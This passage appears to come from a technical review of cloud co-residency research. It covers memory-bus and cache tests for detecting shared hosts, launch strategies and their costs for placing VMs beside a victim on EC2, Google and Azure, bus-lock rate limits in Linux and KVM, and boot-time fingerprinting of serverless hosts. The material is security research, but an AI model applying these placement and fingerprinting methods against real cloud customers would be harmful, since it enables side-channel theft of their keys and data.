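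Varadarajan and colleagues rechecked many of the detected pairs by hand and found no false positives. The recheck used the same memory channel, so it was not fully independent. Still, if two VMs did not share hardware, it would be hard to explain why one consistently slowed by at least 50% only when the other was active. The researchers had less evidence about how many shared hosts they missed, and the AMD tests could have missed the most.

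### Testing many virtual machines

To study how a cloud places VMs, researchers want to test every pair. With n VMs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 VMs require 780 tests and 80 VMs require 3,160. At ten seconds each, the 780 tests would take more than two hours if run one after another. Running them all at once could cause errors, because the tests can disturb each other.

Varadarajan and colleagues divided the pairs of VMs into rounds in which each VM appeared only once. They ran all the tests in a round at the same time, then retested the positive results one at a time. On one of the clouds, this reduced the average time per pair from 46.3 seconds to 2.4. At those rates, testing 780 pairs takes about half an hour instead of about ten hours.

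İnci saved time with a cache test that all 80 EC2 instances could run simultaneously. Instances that detected no competition for the cache were excluded, which left 22 instances and only 231 pairs to test. The search found seven co-resident pairs and one group of three.

An attacker with a single victim doesn't face this quadratic growth, because each of the attacker's VMs needs only one test, against the victim and not against the others. The harder problem is that the victim will not run the receiver.

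### Using the victim's website as the receiver

Varadarajan and colleagues got around this by timing the victim's website. The attacker's VM locks the memory bus while another computer requests pages from the site and measures how long the replies take. The requests must involve enough data that the web server has to fetch some of it from main memory. In the load-based test of 2009, the attacker instead put the victim under load and watched for an effect on the attacker's own VM.

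The researchers tested this on EC2 with a social networking application that ran on three web servers, a database server and a load balancer, which divides incoming requests among the web servers. Only one web server shared a host with the attacker. A free instance requested 212 pages, images and PDF files and measured the response times. The average rose from 4.66 to 10.6 milliseconds when the attacker locked the bus.

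This average hides a much larger delay on the affected server. If the load balancer split the requests evenly and the other two servers still took 4.66 milliseconds, the affected server took

3 × 10.6 − 2 × 4.66 ≈ 22.5 milliseconds,

or nearly five times as long as normal. Adding unaffected servers dilutes the effect. With nine servers, the same delay on one of them would raise the average to

(8 × 4.66 + 22.5) / 9 ≈ 6.6 milliseconds,

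an increase of only about 40%. When Varadarajan and colleagues increased the number of web servers, they too found the signal with nine too weak to use.

A site with many servers is harder to test, although it also gives the attacker more hosts to target. A positive result shows only that the attacker's virtual machine shares a host with one of the site's servers, and doesn't identify which one.

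Steady traffic from other visitors made the slowdown from bus locking easier to detect. When the attacker locked the bus, requests queued up on the server, and each delayed request held up the ones behind it. The benefit stopped growing at 750 to 1,000 simultaneous users, when the load balancer's network connection became the bottleneck and the site was slow whether or not the attacker locked the bus.

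### How bus locking compares with cache tests

*Co-location Detection on the Cloud* (2016) compared bus locking with two cache tests on the same three clouds, and İnci's dissertation gives the detailed results. One of the cache tests was a covert channel, which required control of both VMs. A last-level cache is divided into many small sets, each of which held 20 cache lines on the EC2 hosts in the study. A VM can keep 20 of its own lines in a set, but fewer fit if another VM is filling the same set. On Google's cloud, eight of 80 instances had a confidence score above 50%, and further tests sorted them into four pairs.

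The other cache test, called software profiling, worked without the victim's cooperation. The attacker first learned which parts of the cache a particular encryption program used, then sent requests that made the suspected victim decrypt data, and watched those parts of the cache for activity.

On EC2, İnci monitored about 320 locations in the cache and found two that took longer to read when the victim decrypted data, by an average of four to eight processor cycles over ten experiments. As a second check, İnci triggered a different encryption routine 100 times and looked for activity in another part of the cache. This test requires more preparation than bus locking because the attacker has to know what software the victim uses and how the processor distributes memory addresses across its cache. Researchers had to reverse engineer that distribution.

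Bus locking needed less knowledge of the victim's software, but its effect depended on what that software did. On a laboratory machine, it slowed an Apache web server by a factor of 4.28. It slowed GnuPG, an encryption program that does most of its work inside the processor, by only 29%.

| Test | Does the attacker need to control the victim's VM? | Can it find a neighbour on another processor package? | Worst result | Average result | Best result |
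|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache covert channel | Yes | No | 53% | 73.5% | 93% |
| Software profiling | No | No | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Memory-bus locking | No | Yes | 0.1× slowdown | 3.28× slowdown | 6.1× slowdown |

The three tests can't be ranked from these results, because the first two rows are percentages and the third is a slowdown. A slowdown of 0.1× presumably means that a program took 10% longer, which other tenants' activity could easily hide. İnci concluded that bus locking had the least clear signal in the worst case, while the cache tests were more vulnerable to noise from other tenants. Cache noise on EC2 peaked around 8 p.m. and was lowest around 4 a.m., so the cache tests would work better in the early morning.

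The better test also depends on what the attacker plans to do next. An attacker who wants to steal a key through the last-level cache must be on the victim's processor package, and a successful cache test confirms this. Bus locking also detects neighbours on the other package, where the cache attack would fail. On a laboratory machine with two packages, however, İnci could tell from the length of the delay whether the neighbour was on the same package.

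Heavy testing can attract the provider's attention. İnci was running performance tests on three instances on the same host, each from a different account, when Amazon notified all three accounts of a hardware failure and said it would retire the instances. İnci suspected the tests had set off Amazon's health monitoring.

### Detecting and limiting bus locks

A provider can also target the bus locks directly. An early proposal, *BusMonitor* by Saltaformaggio, Xu and Zhang, built a defense into the hypervisor to stop attackers from misusing the memory bus. Processor makers later added hardware support for detecting these locks.

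Yu and Luck (2021), in *Bus lock detection and handling*, describe Intel's two mechanisms and how Linux uses them. One raises an error when a program attempts a split lock, an atomic operation that straddles two cache lines. The other alerts the operating system after a program has locked the bus, through either a split lock or an atomic operation on memory that the processor does not cache in the usual way.

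Linux can respond to a bus lock by doing nothing, issuing a warning, killing the program or limiting the number of bus locks per second. It issues a warning by default where the hardware supports detection. The highest limit it accepts is 1,000 locks per second for the whole system. Yu and Luck assume that each lock takes 7,000 processor cycles, so 1,000 locks would take seven million of the two billion cycles that a 2 GHz processor runs each second, a slowdown of about 0.35%.

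Such a limit would defeat the 2015 version of the bus test. To halve the speed of memory, a sender would have to keep the bus locked about half the time. At 7,000 cycles per lock, that takes around 143,000 locks per second, or 143 times the highest limit. An attacker could try to detect the remaining 0.35% slowdown by averaging a very large number of measurements, but other tenants' normal activity would probably hide it.

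Cloud customers control their own operating systems and can turn off a Linux setting that limits bus locks inside the VM, so the limit has to come from the hypervisor. Qiang (2021), in *i386*, added one to QEMU, which runs VMs together with KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. When a VM locks the bus, KVM can pause the VM and hand control to QEMU, which enforces the limit. The default value is zero, which means no restriction.

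In *Add bus-lock-ratelimit*, Wiederhake proposed the same option for libvirt, a set of tools for managing VMs, and noted that a hypervisor could count a VM's bus locks and then slow the VM down or kill it.

Phoronix's *AMD Bus Lock Trap Support Merged For Linux 6.13* reported that Linux could now detect bus locks on AMD's Zen 5 processors, years after it could do so on Intel's. A separate AMD feature, Bus Lock Threshold, lets a hypervisor control the bus locks that VMs make. According to a change in the Linux kernel's *KVM* code, each VM has a counter that falls with every bus lock, and the hypervisor intervenes when it reaches zero. KVM starts the counter at zero so that it can intervene at every bus lock. Bonzini merged this support for Linux 6.16.

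Xen, the hypervisor EC2 used in 2009, was further behind. *x86/svm* (Vallejo, 2026) proposed support for the AMD feature in January 2026, and developers were still reviewing its revised version later that month.

All this work was meant to stop one VM from slowing down an entire machine. Qiang gives that reason, and it also appears in the code that prepared the Linux kernel's KVM for the AMD feature. If the limits also make co-residency harder to detect, that is a by-product.

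Whether the bus test still works on a given cloud host depends on the processor and the provider's settings. A comment in Linux 6.16's *bus_lock.c* file describes most systems as lacking split-lock detection, though it may be out of date. The test should work much as it did in 2015 on hosts that lack hardware detection or use QEMU's default setting, but it should fail on hosts with a strict limit.

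Amazon, Google and Microsoft have good reason to limit bus locking, since a customer who continuously locks the bus slows down everyone else on the host. But some older software locks the bus by accident and would run more slowly under a limit. Repeating the 2015 measurements on current instance types would show what limits, if any, each provider has set.

Even a strict limit would not block the cache tests, because they use ordinary memory reads. An attacker relying on these tests alone would miss neighbours on other processor packages. To recognize an uncooperative victim's cache use, the attacker would also have to raise the victim's load or know what software it runs.

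## Launching virtual machines until one lands beside the victim

An attacker who can test for a shared host can launch VMs without knowing which host the victim is on, test each one, keep any that lands beside the victim and shut down the rest. The number of launches this takes depends on the provider's scheduler. On EC2 in 2008, a batch of 20 VMs reached a chosen victim's host about 40% of the time. By 2015, researchers typically had to launch 300 to 400 VMs to reach a chosen victim there, although the attack still cost only a few dollars.

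### Brute force on EC2

Ristenpart and colleagues began with the simplest strategy, launching many VMs over a long period against a large set of targets. Their targets were the 1,686 public web servers that their map of EC2 placed in Zone 3 on the smallest instance type. Over 18 days, starting on October 23, 2008, they launched 1,785 attacking instances, or probes, of the same type in the same zone, mostly in sets of 20. Each probe checked whether it shared a host with any target.

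The probes landed beside 141 targets, a coverage of 8.4%. Coverage is the share of targets with an attacker's VM on the same host. At ten cents per probe, the launches would have cost about $180, or $1.27 for each victim reached. The real coverage was probably higher, because the researchers counted a target only if it was still serving web pages, and their list of targets, made two days before the first launch, missed servers that had started or changed address since.

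All 1,785 probes ran on just 78 hosts, an average of 23 per host, because EC2 kept assigning new probes to hosts that had held earlier ones. Ristenpart and colleagues call this sequential placement locality, which means that two instances often run on the same host when one starts after the other shuts down.

Sequential locality wastes a brute-force attacker's launches. The first 510 probes accounted for 90% of the 141 victims found, and the other 1,275 found only about 14 more. Reaching most of the remaining targets could have taken a huge number of probes. An attacker could perhaps have forced new probes onto new hosts by leaving the old ones running, because EC2 never put two instances from the same account on one host. But this would have cost more, and Amazon's default limit of 20 running instances per account would have required many accounts.

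### Launching soon after the victim

Brute force suits an attacker who will accept any of a thousand victims. To reach a particular one, Ristenpart and colleagues exploited parallel placement locality, which means that instances launched by different accounts at roughly the same time often ran on the same host. The attacker waits for the victim to start an instance, then launches as many VMs as possible of the same type in the same zone, a tactic the researchers called instance flooding.

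Varadarajan and colleagues later suggested why schedulers behave in these ways. A scheduler that packs VMs tightly tends to put new arrivals together, which produces parallel locality. Sequential locality can result when a scheduler is designed to start VMs quickly, because it may choose the machine that last used the same disk image and may still have a copy.

The attacker also has to know when the victim starts an instance. Many customers run servers only when they need them, so an attacker can watch a victim's website until it goes offline, then launch instances when it returns on a new one. If the site uses auto-scaling, the attacker may be able to make it start a new instance by flooding it with requests.

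To measure the odds, Ristenpart and colleagues launched a single victim instance in Zone 1 and, within five minutes, 20 probes from another account. They ran ten trials around midday, ten in the afternoon and ten at night, with a fresh victim each time. At least one probe landed beside the victim in four of the ten trials in each period, or 12 of 30 overall (40%). With only 30 trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

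The attack worked about equally well in all three zones. When the victim account launched 20 instances at once, a batch of 19 or 20 probes landed beside seven of them in one zone and eight in each of the other two.

The attacker didn't have to launch probes right after the victim started, either. In another experiment, the researchers started 40 victims, which EC2 placed on 36 hosts, and launched 20 new probes every hour for about two days, apart from a gap when their scripts failed. The success rate hardly changed, and the probes eventually reached 24 of the 36 hosts. This suggests that parallel locality depended less on the exact time of launch than its name implies. EC2 seems to have assigned new instances to the same small set of hosts for days at a time.

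The researchers also tried the attack on other companies' instances. RightScale and rPath, which sold software and services for EC2, offered free demonstrations that started a fresh instance on request, so the researchers knew exactly when their target launched. In one attempt on RightScale, a probe from their second batch of 20 landed on the target's host. In another, they launched 38 probes at a time from two accounts, and a probe from each account landed on the target's host in the second batch. They also reached an rPath instance with 40 probes, but several rounds of flooding failed against new rPath instances.

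### Victims on crowded hosts

Ristenpart and colleagues believed that the rPath instance they failed to land beside was on a full host. A host could hold at most eight small instances, so once it was full, an attacker could not place one there until another was shut down.

The researchers found some evidence that hosts were harder to reach when they were more crowded, even if they weren't full. In each of ten rounds, they launched 20 victims and then 20 probes. They estimated how crowded each victim's host was by counting the known public web servers on it, which missed every neighbor that didn't run one. The victims that a probe reached had an average of 1.2 such neighbors, and the victims that the probes missed had 1.7. EC2 seems to have been slightly more likely to place new machines on emptier hosts, perhaps to balance the load. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that tight packing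 caused the parallel locality.

In the same experiment, the probes reached 149 of the 200 victims, or 75%, about twice the coverage in the earlier tests. Coverage ranged from eight of 20 victims in the worst round to 18 in the best rounds. The 40% figure comes from one set of trials, and an attacker on another day could have done considerably better or worse.

Attackers probably could not place a virtual machine beside customers who rented the largest instances. The researchers never saw two of these instances share a host, and assumed from the hardware that each had a host to itself.

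### Three clouds in early 2015

Between December 2014 and February 2015, Varadarajan and colleagues carried out the broadest study of launch strategies, on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Azure. In each run, a victim account launched 10, 20 or 30 small VMs, and an attacker account launched at least as many. The researchers then locked the memory bus to test all the VMs for shared hosts. They made at least 190 runs on each cloud and varied the delay between the two launches, the time of day and the region.

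The 190 runs were spread over so many combinations that most got about nine runs, and some fewer, so the percentages are rough. To save money, the researchers kept the same victims running while they relaunched the attacker's VMs after longer and longer delays. On Azure, slow testing stretched the intended one-hour delay to three hours on average and sometimes to ten.

The table gives the average number of co-resident pairs per run in each provider's main test region. A pair is one victim VM and one attacker VM on the same host.

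| Victim VMs and attacker VMs | EC2, no delay | EC2, 1 hour | Google, no delay | Google, 1 hour | Azure, no delay | Azure, 1 hour or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 15.22 | 2.78 |
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 3.57 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 9.67 | 0.67 |
| 30 and 30 | 0 | 3.89 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 24.57 | 4.71 |

On EC2, attacker and victim VMs launched at the same time never shared a host in this region, but this changed quickly if the attacker waited. With 20 VMs on each side, an attacker who launched as soon as the victim's VMs were running reached at least one of them in 30% of runs. The figure was 88% after five minutes, 86% after an hour, and 100% after about four hours, though with so few runs it is hard to tell whether the last three rates really differed. Attackers still had some success after 16 and 32 hours, probably because other customers' VMs had left the victims'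 hosts and made room.

Google's cloud also favored an attacker who waited, but simultaneous launches sometimes worked there.

On Azure, by contrast, simultaneous launches worked best. When both accounts launched the same number of VMs at once, the attacker landed beside at least one victim in 90 to 100% of runs. Launching more VMs could lower the attacker's chances. In the delayed runs with ten victims, an attacker with ten VMs was almost twice as likely to succeed as one with 30. Varadarajan and colleagues suspected that Azure grouped requests of similar size and placed each group on the same set of machines. If so, an attacker would have done best by matching both the size and the timing of the victim's request.

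Azure's high pair counts exaggerate how many victims the attacker reached. If four victim VMs and four attacker VMs share one host, they form 16 pairs. In one run, Azure put 16 of the researchers' VMs on a single host. If eight came from each account, that host would produce 64 pairs, which matches the highest count in any run with ten VMs on each side.

EC2 almost always kept VMs from the same account on separate hosts, and never put more than two of the researchers' VMs on the same host. This separation helps customers whose VMs should not all fail together, but it also helps an attacker, because the VMs in a batch land on different hosts. Google and Azure, by contrast, often put VMs from the same account together, which wasted some of the attacker's launches. *Repttack* (2021) found a similar effect in a simulated cluster of 100 machines. Launching more attack VMs hardly improved the odds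 when several could land on one machine. When the attacker used a scheduler setting that spread them out, the success rate was about 20 to 30% higher.

### Time of day and region

The time of the attack had a small effect in Varadarajan and colleagues' runs with a one-hour delay. On EC2, the success rate was 89% between 2 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time, 73% during the next eight hours and 60% at night. On Google, it was highest at night, at 78%, and lowest in the afternoon, at 61%. The two clouds had different best times and the 2008 trials showed no effect, so an attacker could not have relied on a general rule about when to attack.

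The region mattered more. The researchers repeated some runs in two less popular locations, EC2's region in northern California and a Google zone in western Europe. After an hour's delay, every run in both places produced at least one pair, even with ten VMs on each side. With 30 VMs on each side, the European zone averaged ten pairs, compared with three in Google's main test region. Fewer hosts in these locations could explain the results.

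The results from California may be slightly inflated. In two runs there at the end of January 2015, the researchers saw unusually many co-resident VMs, including three from the same account. They suspected an internal incident at Amazon.

### The cost of a run and the $114 figure

Varadarajan and colleagues calculate the cost of a run by multiplying the number of attacker VMs by the hourly price and by the hours needed to test them. The cheapest run used ten VMs for 17 minutes on Google and cost 14 cents. The most expensive used 30 VMs for almost four and a half hours on Azure and cost about $8. On EC2, where Amazon charged for a full hour even if a VM ran for less, a typical run with 20 attacker VMs cost 52 cents.

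The paper's summary gives a much larger number, stating that co-residency was up to $114 cheaper to achieve in these clouds than under a secure placement policy. The $114 is the estimated extra cost of matching the attack's success rate in a hypothetical data center that places VMs at random on 1,000 hosts.

The estimate starts from the most successful strategies, in which ten attacker VMs reached at least one of ten victims in every run. On Azure, the attacker launched right after the victim. On EC2 and Google, the attacker waited and targeted one of the smaller regions. Under random placement, ten VMs would succeed only about 10% of the time. Varadarajan and colleagues use the random-placement formula described earlier to find how many VMs would match the attack's success rate. Random placement can never guarantee a hit, so a rate of exactly 100% would require infinitely many VMs. The number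 they print, 688, corresponds to a rate of 99.9%. The attacker would therefore need 678 more VMs than the ten in the real attack, and would have to test 688 × 10 = 6,880 pairs. If the tests run one after another and every VM stays on until the last one finishes, the extra cost is

678 × $0.026 × 6.46 hours ≈ $114.

The 6.46 hours imply 3.38 seconds per test. The paper gives 3.85 seconds, which would raise the total to about $130.

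The choice of a 99.9% success rate affects the extra cost far more than this discrepancy does. At 99%, the attacker would need 459 VMs and the extra cost would fall to about $50. It falls so steeply because fewer VMs also take less time to test. Even nine successes in nine runs would be compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, at which the extra cost would be less than $4. Ten VMs did far better in these runs than expected from random placement, but there were too few runs to put a dollar value on the difference.

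### Reaching one chosen victim in 2015

Varadarajan and colleagues counted a run as successful if the attacker reached any of 10 to 30 victims. In the same year, Xu and colleagues published a study of how to reach one particular instance on EC2, which is harder. They launched a target from one account and then probes from another, 20 at a time. If none landed beside the target, they shut down all 20 and tried again. They repeated the experiment 15 times for each of four instance types.

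Xu and colleagues had to launch an average of 300 to 400 probes per target, in 15 to 20 rounds. They never reached two of their targets, both medium-sized instances, despite launching more than 1,000 probes over two different days. One possible reason they give for such failures is that the host was full. Targets in private networks were even harder to reach, and the researchers reached only 18 of 40.

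EC2 had evidently become more difficult for attackers since 2008. Xu and colleagues report that, in a 2012 study, Wu, Xu and Wang needed 160 small "micro" instances to get one co-resident pair. The pair could be any two instances from different accounts, which is easier to achieve than landing beside a chosen target.

Xu and colleagues also tested for parallel locality, meaning whether launching at a similar time to the victim helped an attacker share its host. They had two accounts launch 20 micro instances each, either simultaneously or 10 minutes, one hour or four hours apart, and repeated this until two instances shared a host. It took a similar number of launches at every delay, so they concluded that timing no longer gave an attacker much of an advantage.

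### Comparing the studies

The 86% success rate with 20 attacker VMs is for landing beside any one of 20 victims, while the 300 launches are needed to reach a single victim. The first goal is easier because any of 400 attacker-victim pairs could share a host, compared with only 20 pairs when the same 20 attacker VMs target one victim.

One way to compare the studies is to estimate the chance that one attacker VM lands beside a given victim. None of the studies reports this rate, but dividing the number of co-resident pairs by the number of possible pairs gives a rough estimate. Multiplying that by 20 gives the chance that a batch of 20 VMs, all on different hosts, reaches a given victim.

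| Setting | Co-resident pairs | Chance per pair | Chance for 20 VMs against one victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 in 2008, single victims (Ristenpart and colleagues) | 12 of 600 | 2.0% | 40% |
| EC2 in early 2015, 20 victims, one hour's delay (Varadarajan and colleagues) | 3.57 of 400 | 0.9% | 18% |
| EC2 by 2015, chosen targets (Xu and colleagues) | 1 of 300 to 400 | 0.3% | 6% |
| Random placement on 1,000 hosts | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

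The table uses 2.0% for the 2008 rate because EC2 put one account's instances on different hosts. If the 20 launches had been independent, so that two could land on the same host, the rate would be 2.5%.

The row for early 2015 shows that the attacker landed beside at least one of the 20 victims in 86% of runs, but any particular victim had only an 18% chance of getting an attacker as a neighbor.

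These rates are approximate, and each row depends on the runs chosen. The 0.9% is the highest rate among the six combinations that Varadarajan and colleagues tried on EC2 with an hour's delay, and the other five gave 0.4 to 0.6%. For 2008, using the experiment on crowded hosts would give 3.7% instead of 2.0%. İnci's search among 80 EC2 instances, described earlier, found the equivalent of ten co-resident pairs among 3,160, or 0.3%. Together, the measurements suggest that an attacker's chance per VM on EC2 fell several-fold between 2008 and 2015.

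The 0.3% rate was still much better than chance. A real data center has far more than 1,000 hosts. With 50,000 hosts, random placement would give each attacker VM a 0.002% chance of landing beside a given victim, less than a hundredth of the 0.3% rate.

The attack also remained cheap, because prices had fallen along with the odds of success. In 2008, a batch of 20 VMs cost $2 and succeeded 40% of the time, so a success cost about $5 on average. At the 2015 price of $0.026 per hour, a batch cost $0.52. A success then cost about $3 at an 18% chance per batch, or about $9 at 350 launches per success. These averages assume every batch has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic if the victim's host is full.

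### An unexplained gap between simultaneous and targeted launches

Besides attacking chosen targets, Xu and colleagues ran more than 40 rounds in which two accounts each launched 20 instances at the same moment. They found five pairs, with one instance from each account, that shared a host. Forty rounds contain 16,000 possible pairs, so the rate was about 0.03%, roughly a tenth of the rate in their targeted attacks.

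Xu and colleagues needed five to eight rounds with 20 victims to get a co-resident pair. If a single victim took 15 to 20 rounds to reach, 20 victims should have produced about one pair per round, because each round offered 20 times as many possible pairs.

EC2 may have deliberately separated VMs launched at the same moment, as the zero hits in Varadarajan and colleagues' simultaneous launches suggest, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, a short delay should have made a large difference in both studies. Varadarajan and colleagues' success rate rose from zero to 88% with a five-minute delay, but Xu and colleagues saw little change with delays of ten minutes to four hours. Xu and colleagues repeated each delay only five times, which could hide a small effect but probably not a tenfold one.

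The method of checking does not explain the gap either. Xu and colleagues saved time by testing only pairs whose internal addresses fell in the same block of 256. This may have missed some shared hosts, but they used the same filter in both kinds of experiment. Counting the two targets they never reached does not explain the gap, because it changes the targeted rate only slightly. If the other targets took about 350 launches each, adding 1,000 launches for each failure lowers the rate from 0.29% to about 0.26%.

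The two research groups may have measured different parts of EC2. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of delay with an older instance type on the shared network, while Varadarajan and colleagues used a newer type that ran only in private networks. Xu and colleagues inferred from Amazon's naming scheme that the newer type ran on its own kind of server. A smaller pool of hosts with its own placement rules could explain why Varadarajan and colleagues succeeded more often and saw a strong effect of delay. It would not explain the gap within Xu and colleagues' results. For an attacker with one chosen victim, Xu and colleagues' targeted launches are the better guide because they tested that task directly.

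### Measurements since 2016

Attackers could evidently still place a VM beside a victim on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Azure in the mid-2010s. In October 2015, a Worcester Polytechnic Institute press release, *Researchers show how side-channel attacks can be used to steal encryption keys*, described how a team led by Berk Sunar and Thomas Eisenbarth placed a VM on the same EC2 host as a target and recovered the target's 2,048-bit encryption key. The following year, *Co-location Detection on the Cloud* reported that an attacker could still reach specific targets on all three clouds.

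Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements of VM placement on these clouds since then. Some later studies, such as *Repttack*, rely on simulation, while others look for new ways to manipulate schedulers. Shao and colleagues describe an attack by Makrani and colleagues designed to mislead schedulers based on machine learning by disguising how the attacker's programs use the processor. Such studies show what an attacker might try, but not how likely it is to work on a current public cloud.

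The rates from 2015 are a poor guide to those odds because they come from old instance types, and many come from a network that Amazon has since closed. An attacker today might need ten VMs or ten thousand, and only the providers are well placed to know. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) says that cloud vendors remain skeptical that attackers can get onto a victim's host. For VMs, there is little recent public evidence to confirm or refute that view.

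The recent measurements on public clouds concern serverless platforms, where attackers cannot choose a zone or a processor model. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) point out that the containers running customers' code start and stop frequently.

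## Placement in serverless and container platforms

Customers of a serverless platform upload a container, which holds a program and the libraries it needs, and choose a region and an amount of memory and processor capacity. The platform starts copies of the container when requests arrive and shuts them down when demand falls. An attacker therefore has few of the choices that made up a launch strategy on EC2.

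Serverless and container platforms make it easy and cheap to launch containers in bulk. On Google Cloud Run, Zhao and colleagues started 800 containers by opening 800 connections to their own program, and the platform charged little or nothing for idle containers. After working out how Cloud Run chose hosts, they could place containers beside 61 to 100% of a victim account's containers for less than $30.

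### Early tests on Heroku, Lambda, Azure and Google

In a 2015 study, Varadarajan and colleagues found an early sign that container platforms were vulnerable. On Heroku, which hosts web applications, they expanded one application to 30 containers, waited five minutes and did the same with another. Containers from the two applications shared a machine in six of ten attempts. The experiment was free because it finished so quickly.

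The researchers could easily test whether two containers were on the same machine because such containers shared an operating system. They often had the same public IP address, and they could read the same count of hardware interrupts. But the researchers controlled both applications. An attacker would have needed a software flaw in the victim's application to read the count from inside it or make it open an outside connection.

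*Peeking Behind the Curtains of Serverless Platforms* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied three larger services: AWS Lambda, Azure Functions and Google Cloud Functions. The researchers launched more than 50,000 containers, mostly in the second half of 2017. On Lambda and Azure, the containers ran inside VMs that the provider managed, so they asked whether two customers' containers ever shared a VM.

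Lambda gave each customer separate VMs and packed that customer's containers tightly onto them. In one test, the containers filled the available memory of more than 89% of the VMs. Researchers could tell which containers shared a VM from an identifier in a system file. They confirmed that the identifier was reliable by writing a known amount of data to disk from one container and looking for the increase in another's disk statistics. A week of disk tests between two accounts also found no shared VMs.

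This separation applied only between AWS accounts. Some companies ran their customers' code on Lambda under a single account, so Lambda treated all of it as belonging to one customer. Wang and colleagues tried one such service, Backand, and placed containers from two Backand accounts in the same VM within a few tries. They failed on another, Zapier, which had more than a million users and limited how fast they could launch containers.

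The Lambda result also doesn't show whether different customers' VMs shared a physical host. Most of the VMs had two virtual cores and 3.75 GB of memory, the same as an ordinary EC2 instance type. A host could presumably hold many VMs of that size, and they could belong to different customers.

Azure put different customers' containers in the same VM in 2017. When Wang and colleagues launched 500 containers from each of two accounts, 30% of them shared a VM with a container from the other account. In a more realistic test, they launched 500 attacking containers against a victim with either five or 100 containers. On average, 0.12% of the attacking containers (fewer than one per round) shared a VM with the smaller victim's containers, and 3.82% (about 19 per round) with the larger victim's.

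When the researchers repeated the tests in May 2018, they found no VMs with containers from both accounts, even with 500 victim containers, and concluded that Azure had fixed the problem. As with Lambda, the fix applied to VMs, and customers may still have shared hosts.

Google hid the most about its underlying machines. Wang and colleagues found no identifier for the host, and performance varied too much for them to build a reliable covert channel. Studying placement on Google's platform therefore required another way to recognize a host.

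### Recognizing a host by its boot time

Zhao and colleagues found a way to identify a container's host using the processor's clock. Cloud Run offered two environments for running containers. The default at the time of the study, which they call Gen 1, used gVisor, a program that sits between the container and the host's operating system. gVisor hid the host's IP address, processor model and uptime from programs that requested them through the operating system. But a program could also get such information directly from the processor, using instructions that need no special privileges and that gVisor did not intercept.

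One of these instructions reads the timestamp counter. On modern processors, this counter starts at zero when the machine boots and then rises at a fixed rate. Dividing its value by the rate gives the time since the machine booted, so

boot time = current time − counter value / counter frequency.

Suppose the counter reads 1,728 trillion and rises two billion times a second. The host has been running for 864,000 seconds, so it booted ten days ago. Two containers on the same host calculate the same boot time, whenever they take the measurement. Hosts rarely boot at the same moment, because providers restart them at different times for maintenance, after failures or to save power. Zhao and colleagues combined the boot time with the processor model to make a fingerprint of each host.

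The measurement is slightly noisy because a little time passes between reading the counter and reading the current time. Without rounding, containers on the same host would compute slightly different boot times and appear to be on different hosts. If the rounding is too coarse, hosts that booted a few minutes apart look like one. Zhao and colleagues tested rounding intervals from 0.0001 to 1,000 seconds, found that anything between 0.1 and 1 second worked almost perfectly, and chose 1 second. In 15 trials with 800 containers each, spread over three data centers, the fingerprints sorted the containers by host without error in 14 trials and with very few errors in the other.

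A rough calculation shows why boot times measured to the second are precise enough to tell hosts apart. If 1,702 hosts, the number the researchers eventually found in the largest data center, had booted at random moments over 30 days, the chance that any two shared the same second would be about 43%. If any did, probably only one pair would be confused, and the processor model might still distinguish them. Real hosts don't boot at random, but the trials suggest that their boot times were spread out enough.

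Boot times are less useful for identifying VMs. Wang and colleagues tried an earlier group's method of distinguishing Lambda's VMs by boot time, and it counted only 600 VMs when there were 940. Lambda kept a pool of VMs ready for use, and many of them had evidently started together.

### Why the fingerprint drifts

The fingerprint does not last forever, because the attacker doesn't know the counter's exact frequency. Zhao and colleagues took it from the processor's name, such as "Intel Xeon CPU @ 2.00GHz", but the true frequency of each machine differs from this by a small constant amount. If the stated frequency is f and the error is ε, then two measurements taken a time Δt apart give boot times that differ by

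Δt × ε / f.

An error of 2,000 Hz in 2 GHz is one part in a million, which shifts the computed boot time by 0.086 seconds a day, or a full second in about 12 days. The fingerprint changes when the computed boot time crosses a rounding boundary, which happens sooner if it started close to that boundary.

To measure the drift, the researchers ran 50 containers in each data center for a week and recorded their fingerprints every hour. The boot times drifted almost perfectly linearly, as the formula predicts. About 10% of the fingerprints would expire within two days, but the rest would last long enough to follow a host through many rounds of launches.

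The researchers also tried to measure the frequency themselves by reading the counter twice, about a tenth of a second apart. This worked on most hosts, but on 58 of 586 the results varied so much that two containers on the same host could compute quite different boot times. The researchers therefore kept the stated frequency and accepted the drift.

### A weaker fingerprint inside virtual machines

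Cloud Run's other environment, Gen 2, runs each container inside a lightweight VM. The hypervisor records the host's counter value when the VM starts and subtracts it from every later reading. Inside the VM, the counter therefore appears to have started at zero when the VM did, so the formula gives the VM's boot time instead of the host's.

The subtraction does not change how fast the counter rises. The host measures its counter's true frequency when it boots, and the hypervisor passes this number to the VM so the VM can keep accurate time. Zhao and colleagues used the true frequency as the fingerprint because it varies slightly between machines. It was easier to read than in Gen 1 because a customer fully controls the operating system inside the VM.

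Linux records the frequency only to the nearest 1,000 Hz, and each value was shared by two hosts on average. Only 48% of the pairs of containers with matching fingerprints were on the same host, so a match still needs checking. Containers on the same host always had matching fingerprints, because the host measures the frequency once and gives every VM the same number. A mismatch therefore proves that two containers are on different hosts.

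### Checking 800 containers in two minutes

Zhao and colleagues checked the fingerprints' accuracy with an independent test of which containers shared a host. The test used a covert channel through the processor's random number generator. Containers on the same host slow each other down when they all request random numbers at once. Few programs use the generator, so other customers' activity caused such a slowdown less than 1% of the time.

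Testing 800 containers two at a time, as earlier studies had done with VMs, would take 800 × 799 / 2 = 319,600 tests. At a tenth of a second each, the tests would run for 8.9 hours and cost about $645, because all the containers have to stay active. On EC2, İnci reduced the number of tests by setting aside every instance that detected no competition. This would not have helped on Cloud Run, which put many containers from the same account on each host, so every container would have detected some competition.

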